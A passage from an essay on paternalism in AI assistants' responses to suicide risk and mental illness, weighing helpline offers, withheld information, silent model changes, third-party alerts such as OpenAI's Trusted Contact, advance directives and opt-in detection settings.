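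These objections don't rule out every intervention. The bystander at Mill's bridge may pull the man back despite having no license and no relationship with him. A company may also be the only one that knows about the danger, as OpenAI was when Rottenberg described her plan. Scale can help too, because a company can test a response on many volunteers and correct it everywhere. But the objections have the most force against drastic responses, because a stranger needs much less evidence to shout a warning than to have someone taken to a hospital.

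### Applying the arguments to four responses

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed three criteria for justified paternalism, which Sunstein and Thaler summarize. The person's judgment must be impaired, the intervention must be temporary and reversible, and it must prevent serious and irreversible harm. Suicide clearly meets the third criterion, so the difficult questions for an assistant are whether the user's judgment is impaired and whether the intervention is reversible.

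Offering a helpline number hardly needs this justification. Dworkin doesn't count merely providing information as paternalism, and Mill always allows advice. If the assistant is wrong about Nadia, she can ignore the number and continue with her request. The offer becomes a restriction only if the assistant repeats it instead of answering.

Withholding information is harder to justify because it affects people who have good reasons to ask. Mill discussed a similar problem with the sale of poisons. He accepted warning labels, since no buyer could object to knowing that a substance is poisonous, but he opposed requiring a medical certificate for every sale because this would make legitimate use expensive and sometimes impossible. Dworkin adds that restricting some people to protect others may need stronger reasons, because the people restricted aren't the ones protected. This applies to a crime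 writer who can't get an answer because someone else might misuse it.

A company doesn't have to supply everything users request, and refusing to help is less coercive than physically stopping someone. A temporary refusal during an apparent crisis resembles Dworkin's waiting period, and is defensible if it covers only information that would help someone harm themselves. The assistant should say what it is withholding and help with the rest of the request. It should not hide a medicine's side effects or a patient's legal rights from someone because they seem sad.

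Silently changing the model is harder to defend than a refusal, even though it seems gentler because the user still gets an answer. Users can't opt out of a change they don't know about, so it fails Sunstein and Thaler's condition that people be able to opt out. It also assumes from a single message that the user's judgment is impaired. A notice might alarm someone who is paranoid, so a safer reply may be worth a little secrecy for a few people. But most users would get nearly all of the benefit even with a notice, so Dworkin's rule about using the least restrictive means supports telling them.

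Contacting a third party without consent is the least reversible of the four. To justify calling Nadia's sister, a company would need strong evidence that Nadia was in immediate danger and couldn't decide for herself, and that talking to Nadia had failed or was no longer possible. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a comparable standard for physical restraint, which must be necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is.

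A user's disclosure could sometimes provide this evidence, though a classifier score can't. If a user said they were attempting suicide and then became too confused to answer, the situation would resemble Mill's example of an unsafe bridge, when there is no time to warn the person crossing. The company would be right to call for help if it could find the user. In less extreme cases, a user could give permission in advance, as Odysseus did, so that nobody has to guess what they would have agreed to.

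### Two hard cases

Suppose a man with terminal cancer lives where assisted dying is lawful. He asks an assistant who can apply and how long the process takes, and adds that he is ready to die. A classifier might correctly detect that he wants to die and give him a very high score for suicidal intent. But wanting to die doesn't show that he lacks the capacity to make that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a dialysis patient who accepts death as the only escape from an unbearable life. Others may disagree with that choice, but they can understand it.

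The assistant should answer his question, explain how to raise the subject with a doctor, and mention palliative care. It could also ask whether his pain is under control or whether he feels like a burden, provided its answer doesn't depend on his reply. It doesn't need to judge his capacity, because others will. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a positive capacity assessment is the central precondition for assisted dying in every jurisdiction that allows it. The assistant can't verify that the man has cancer, but if he has invented it, explaining the lawful procedure mainly directs him to a doctor.

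The case is harder if his suffering is psychiatric. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* describes a dispute over whether the difficulty of assessing capacity justifies excluding such patients from assisted death altogether. Olié and colleagues worry that doctors may overlook impairment, and suggest that a standard capacity interview could have prevented some assisted deaths in the Netherlands. An assistant can't resolve this dispute, but it could explain the law accurately and still treat the conversation as a possible crisis, because offering support doesn't require withholding legal information.

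Suppose a widow tells an assistant every evening that her late husband speaks to her through the radio. She sleeps well, sees her friends and pays her bills. OpenAI's mental health taxonomy includes isolated delusions, so a system might flag her. But soft paternalism is justified only when there is a harm to prevent, and here there is none. Clinicians also have to distinguish a loss of contact with reality from beliefs that are part of someone's religion or culture, which is hard to do from a transcript.

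The assistant doesn't have to agree with her. If she asks, it can say that it doesn't believe the voice is her husband's, and she is free to ignore that. It also shouldn't encourage her by inventing messages from him, because a company's duty not to make a delusion worse is stronger than its right to cure one.

Her belief would matter much more if she said her husband had told her to stop taking her heart medication. Like the woman with gangrene, she might then fail to appreciate a danger to herself. The assistant should explain the risk, ask what she plans to do and urge her to call her doctor before she stops. Concern about that decision would not justify keeping a lasting note that she hears voices.

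## Settings that let users choose

While well, a user can agree to accept help that they might refuse in a crisis. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for ChatGPT relies on this kind of advance permission. Other designs give users choices at an earlier step, such as whether the assistant looks for signs of distress, how readily it reacts to them and what it remembers afterwards.

### How Trusted Contact works

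OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026, for adults with personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works as follows:

1. The user opens the settings and enters the email address, and preferably also the phone number, of one adult they trust.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, ChatGPT tells the user, who can choose someone else.
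3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start that conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief message. The contact learns that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, but receives no part of the conversation.

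Suppose Nadia has named her sister as her trusted contact. The notice in step 4 protects her more than anything else in the design, because she learns about the flag before a reviewer sees her chat. She could call her sister and explain that she was only exhausted. But OpenAI describes no way for her to refuse the review or cancel the alert. She can remove her sister in the settings at any time, but it is unclear whether that would stop an alert already under way. If it would, Trusted Contact doesn't hold her to her earlier choice the way the ropes held Odysseus to his.

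Keeping the transcript from the contact protects the user's privacy but makes the alert hard to interpret. Nadia's sister couldn't tell whether Nadia had described a plan or made a bitter joke, and Nadia might have to reveal much of the conversation to calm her. OpenAI's sample message at least warns the contact that its systems may have misunderstood.

The feature also gives OpenAI a new record of whom Nadia trusts, because the company stores the contact's details and whether they accepted. The feature doesn't cover mania, so it wouldn't help the sleepless user who feels invincible and wants to drive. It also can't help people who have nobody to name. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues of people with recent mental health problems, 40 percent said they had turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to talk to.

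The same survey gives some support to involving friends. Participants whose assistant had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, although people with close friends may have mentioned them more often and so received more of these suggestions. Suggestions of professional or crisis support were not detectably associated with contacting either a professional or a trusted person.

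### NPR's test and the views of specialists

In September 2026, NPR tested how easily people would find Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT but had never received a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague, Megan Lim, then created an account. ChatGPT prompted her to choose a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the assistant suggested she might be thinking of another app. It described the feature correctly only after Chatterjee told it the app was ChatGPT.

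OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work with ChatGPT's voice feature, which may explain the wrong answer. A more serious problem is that the sign-up process didn't mention the feature, although this was tested with only one new account. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. That could be too late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

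Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the setup fairly simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In discussions with her group, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts had asked for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

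Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anyone. A trained clinician can help them think about whom to choose, but Lockman doesn't believe a chatbot can do the same. She still considers the feature another opportunity for human support.

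In OpenAI's announcement, the head of the American Psychological Association praised the feature for preserving users' "choice and autonomy". His organization had worked with OpenAI on it, so his praise is weaker support than an independent opinion would be.

### Asking instead of inferring

An assistant that notices an ambiguous remark can ask what the user meant, as Kaveladze and colleagues recommend. It could also ask before anything worrying comes up. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) borrow a practice from psychotherapy called role induction, in which a therapist explains how sessions work and what the limits of confidentiality are before the client reveals anything sensitive. When a conversation first turned to mental health, the assistant would explain what it can and can't do and ask what kind of support the user wants. It would then use the answer to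 guide the rest of the chat.

Nadia might answer that she just wants to complain for ten minutes, which would give the assistant less reason to treat every complaint as a symptom. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study rated being asked what help they wanted at 4.07 out of 5 for importance, almost as high as crisis detection.

This design still requires the assistant to infer when a conversation is about mental health. But concluding that Nadia is talking about her mood is a much smaller step than concluding that she is ill. Her answer may be more sensitive than a classifier score, and it stays in the transcript for as long as the company keeps the chat. Asking also fails when people hide their intentions, as many do with clinicians.

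A user's choice means little if the assistant keeps asking until it gets a different answer. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines how chatbots respond after a user refuses to contact anyone else. Under its coding rules, the refusal lasts for the rest of the conversation, even if the topic changes. The rules also cover whether the chatbot presses the user again, explores what prevents them from seeking help, or endorses confiding only in the chatbot.

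Exploring the obstacle is probably the best of these responses. The woman who feared that a hospital stay would leave her husband without care needed someone to look after him more than she needed another helpline number. An assistant could help her look for temporary care and explain what a call to a professional would involve, while leaving her to decide whether to make it.

### Instructions written in advance

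Some people with a mental illness write a psychiatric advance directive, which sets out how they want to be treated if they lose the capacity to decide. In *Delusions by design*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues propose a version for AI assistants. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) explains that the patient, ideally with a clinician, would list themes from past delusions and early warning signs, and give the assistant permission to "gently intervene" if any of these reappeared. The patient could also write a calming message for the assistant to show them later.

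Suppose the sleepless driver had given the assistant this instruction after an earlier manic episode: "If I say I've stopped sleeping and feel invincible, tell me to give my brother the car keys." The assistant would have good reason to take the message about driving seriously. A short-story writer who had given no such instruction could get help with the same sentence without advice about sleep.

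Pendse and colleagues would invite every user to write such instructions, partly because some people with no history of psychosis have reportedly developed delusions while using chatbots. Users could, for example, ask for more reality checks in a crisis, or for encouragement to talk to a particular person. The assistant could also ask about their close friends so that it could later suggest talking to one of them.

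These instructions contain very sensitive data, possibly including a diagnosis and the content of past delusions, but the user chooses what to include and can correct it. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do if a manic user tells it to ignore the instructions. The user could settle this in advance, for example by specifying that any change takes effect only after two days. Similarly, Dutch law provides for self-binding directives, which let people consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse during a crisis.

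The evidence on psychiatric directives is promising but mixed. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 adults in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been in a psychiatric hospital against their will during the previous year. The researchers randomly chose half to receive a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, a trained supporter who had also experienced mental illness. The others received information about directives and could choose to write one.

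In the group offered help, 55 percent completed a directive, compared with 7 percent of the others. Over the next year, 27 percent of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the others. The share admitted to a psychiatric hospital for any reason did not clearly differ between the groups.

The directives may not explain all of this benefit. Of the 196 people offered help, 53 had a compulsory admission, about 25 fewer than would have at the other group's rate. But only 29 of the 196 used a directive during a crisis, and care followed the directive in only 22 of those cases. Talking to a peer worker may have helped in other ways. *Advance decision-making in mental health* also describes two larger studies of such advance plans that found no overall reduction in compulsory treatment.

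Instructions for an assistant would be easier to follow than instructions for a hospital, because they mostly concern what the assistant writes. But people would probably write them without a peer worker's help, and the French trial suggests that few complete such a document on their own.

### Adjustable sensitivity

A company could let users choose whether the assistant responds only to direct statements about suicide or also asks about hints. Lin's experiment suggests that this is technically feasible, since telling models to count only explicitly reported symptoms greatly reduced the share of people they flagged.

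People also have good reasons to want different thresholds. In the earlier example, showing a helpline message was worthwhile when the chance of a crisis was above 0.2 percent. If a crime writer finds the message ten times as annoying as other users do, that writer's threshold rises to about 2 percent.

However, someone in despair could turn the sensitivity down just when they need help. A company could apply increases immediately and delay reductions by a day, which is much longer than severe suicidal desire usually lasts. The crime writer would then have to put up with the messages for one more day. A user who chooses the highest sensitivity may also reveal to the company that they expect a crisis.

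### Temporary chats and memory switches

Users can also limit what an assistant carries from one conversation to the next. In ChatGPT, temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or add to the assistant's memory, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. With memory turned off, Nadia could ask about her dog on Thursday without the ordinary memory feature bringing up what she wrote on Tuesday.

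Neither setting necessarily stops a classifier from scoring the current conversation. It is also unclear whether either prevents ChatGPT from writing or using a safety summary. If neither does, a user who turns off memory may wrongly believe the assistant starts afresh each time. OpenAI could fix this by stating next to the memory switch what it doesn't cover, or by adding a separate switch for safety summaries.

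These settings fail people whose danger becomes clear only over several conversations. Someone who mentions a plan in one temporary chat and says goodbye in another may get two replies that each look harmless. That is a real drawback, but a company that secretly connected the chats would be deceiving users about the privacy setting.

### Dashboards that show the assistant's picture of the user

The probes that estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status come from a project by Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), who built a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates beside the conversation and updates them as the user types. Users can correct a wrong estimate, and the system then adjusts the model's internal numbers to change later replies.

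A few words can change the estimates. Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports that "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and that mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. In a study with 19 participants, Chen and colleagues found that people liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control. The dashboard also helped some of them notice biased answers.

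A dashboard for mental states could show Nadia that the assistant thinks she may be suicidal, and she could correct this to "tired". The assistant could accept her correction when replying to her, since a mistake would usually do little harm and it could respond to any later disclosure. A company deciding whether to alert someone should treat her correction as evidence but not proof, because a person in danger might also deny being suicidal.

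However, as the comparison with simple word counts showed, a probe's estimate may not reflect anything the model uses in its reply. Nadia would learn more from the scores and notes that the company's systems actually use, but reading them might upset her. Pendse and colleagues warn that showing users a model's intermediate reasoning could make them feel pathologized or manipulated. A company could reduce this risk by showing the information only when a user asks for it.

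Later research has concentrated on helping users predict the chatbot's behavior rather than correct its picture of them. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a display of a model's changing internal state with 246 people. The display made them better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behavior. It could help users notice when an assistant has become more cautious even though its tone hasn't changed. Such displays may also slow people down. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who were shown predictions about a chatbot's personality had to engage with those predictions before chatting, while the comparison group could start immediately.

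A simpler option is a summary of the user's concerns and coping steps that the user could inspect, correct or delete, as Varadarajan and colleagues suggest. One participant already used AI to organize thoughts before therapy. Such a summary could serve some of the same purpose as OpenAI's safety summaries, but Nadia could check it for misquotes.

### Detection on the user's own device

A phone or computer could run a small classifier and show a helpline number without sending the result to anyone, so no company employee would read the conversation because of it. Apple's Communication Safety feature already does something similar for images in children's messages. It checks them on the device, blurs any in which it detects nudity and offers advice. Apple dropped a plan to alert the parents of younger children after critics warned that this could endanger some of the children.

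A detector with 99 percent specificity would still produce about eight million false alarms a week among ChatGPT's users, but each would only put an unneeded message on someone's screen. The company would receive no record of them, so nobody could subpoena such records from the company or steal them from its servers.

On-device detection protects users less than it seems to if the assistant itself runs on the company's servers, because the company still receives the conversation. Keeping the conversation private would require running the whole assistant on the device, which usually means using a smaller, less capable model. A small classifier may also make more mistakes, and the company would have trouble finding them unless users volunteered to share their chats.

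This design can't get help to someone who ignores the message on the screen. It could let the user send a prewritten text to a friend with one tap, but the user would have to choose to send it. It also offers little protection from someone who has access to the device, such as a controlling partner who sees a crisis message appear.

### Whether people at risk would opt in

The main objection to optional settings is that the people who most need them may never turn them on. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16 percent of participants said AI was their only support, and 70 percent of this group had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. These people may have nobody to name as a contact, or may not want to worry the people they know.

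Willingness to use a protective measure is also a poor predictor of actual use. *Psychiatric Advance Directives, a Possible Way to Overcome Coercion and Promote Empowerment* reports that 50 to 75 percent of mental health patients in two studies were interested in directives, but patients rarely use them. Those who had recently received involuntary treatment were less interested. One reason may be distrust, since clinicians in most places can override a directive if they consider the risk high enough. In Dutch interviews for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, patients and professionals also blamed professionals' lack of knowledge, a problem similar to the one NPR found with Trusted Contact.

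The gap is even larger for directives about end-of-life care. *Associations of health literacy, personality traits, and pro-individualism* reports that about 80 percent of survey respondents in Taiwan were willing, or very likely to be ready, to complete one. Fewer than 0.2 percent of adults there had completed one by the end of 2021. Taiwan requires a consultation first, so the gap should be smaller for a simple app setting.

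How much this matters depends on who opts in. Suppose 2 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users turned on crisis detection, and these users were ten times as likely as average to show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would catch 216,000 true cases and raise about 158,000 false alarms. Compared with checking everyone, it would catch a fifth of the true cases and raise about 2 percent of the false alarms.

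But if those who opted in were half as likely as average to be in crisis, the detector would catch about 10,800 cases, and only 6 percent of its flags would be correct. OpenAI could help show which scenario is more accurate by publishing how many people use Trusted Contact and how often reviewers confirm the flags.

Defaults can greatly affect how many people agree to something. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), 42 percent of respondents agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 percent when they had to opt out. When they had to choose without a default, 79 percent agreed. Many people who don't opt in may therefore be willing to, but never get around to it.

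This supports asking about Trusted Contact when someone creates an account. Users would learn about the feature from an optional prompt, while a required choice would also make them answer before continuing. One of the answers should be "no one", since a company can't supply a trusted friend by default. OpenAI would also have to ask its existing users, who greatly outnumber new ones.

Requiring people to choose doesn't guarantee that they will agree. When Texas made drivers decide about organ donation in the 1990s, roughly 80 percent refused. Pendse and colleagues also warn that additional steps could discourage people from seeking support, since many turn to chatbots because they are easy to use. One question at sign-up seems a small burden, but a long questionnaire about past crises could deter someone who needs help that night.

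A company could still offer a minimum of light responses to people who refuse or ignore every option, such as a direct question and a helpline number. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants strongly endorsed suggestions of professional or crisis support. But none of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline, so the minimum should also include help with a practical next step. Anything that involves a human reader, a lasting record or a message to someone else could then remain optional.

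### What the law leaves optional

State laws on companion chatbots require detection and referrals, so a covered company probably can't let users turn off detection altogether. It may still be able to let users choose how the referral appears. It may also be able to run detection on users' devices, since the requirements common to all twelve state laws don't seem to specify where detection takes place.

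Those common requirements also don't include alerting a relative, carrying a note into later conversations or looking for depression, mania or emotional dependence. A company could make all of these opt-in, though it may have less freedom in the three states that also require an escalation procedure. California requires companies to report the number of referrals each year but doesn't require names, so a company could comply without keeping a crisis history for each user.

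The table compares four designs for detecting signs of suicide risk. On-device detection could be opt-in or opt-out. The version in the table is on by default, but users can turn it off, and it sends nothing to the company.

| Design | People reached | Data kept | Harm from false alarms | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Everyone, including people who would never sign up | The conversation and possibly scores, flags and notes | Many false alarms; minor if they lead to a helpline message, serious if they lead to an outside alert | Very little, apart from ignoring the response or leaving the service |
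| Opt-out | Nearly everyone, if few people change the default | The same as always-on for those who stay in | Nearly as many false alarms, though people who are often flagged by mistake can leave | Good for people who know about the setting, little for others |
| Opt-in | Probably a minority, perhaps without the most isolated people | Any contact or instructions the user adds, as well as the conversation and any flags | Far fewer false alarms, though an alert can still strain a relationship | High, if users can see and change what they agreed to |
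| On-device | Most people with a suitable device, but only with help on the screen | No score or flag at the company, though it may still hold the conversation | As many false alarms as always-on or more, but normally only the user sees them | High, though someone in crisis can ignore the message or turn detection off |
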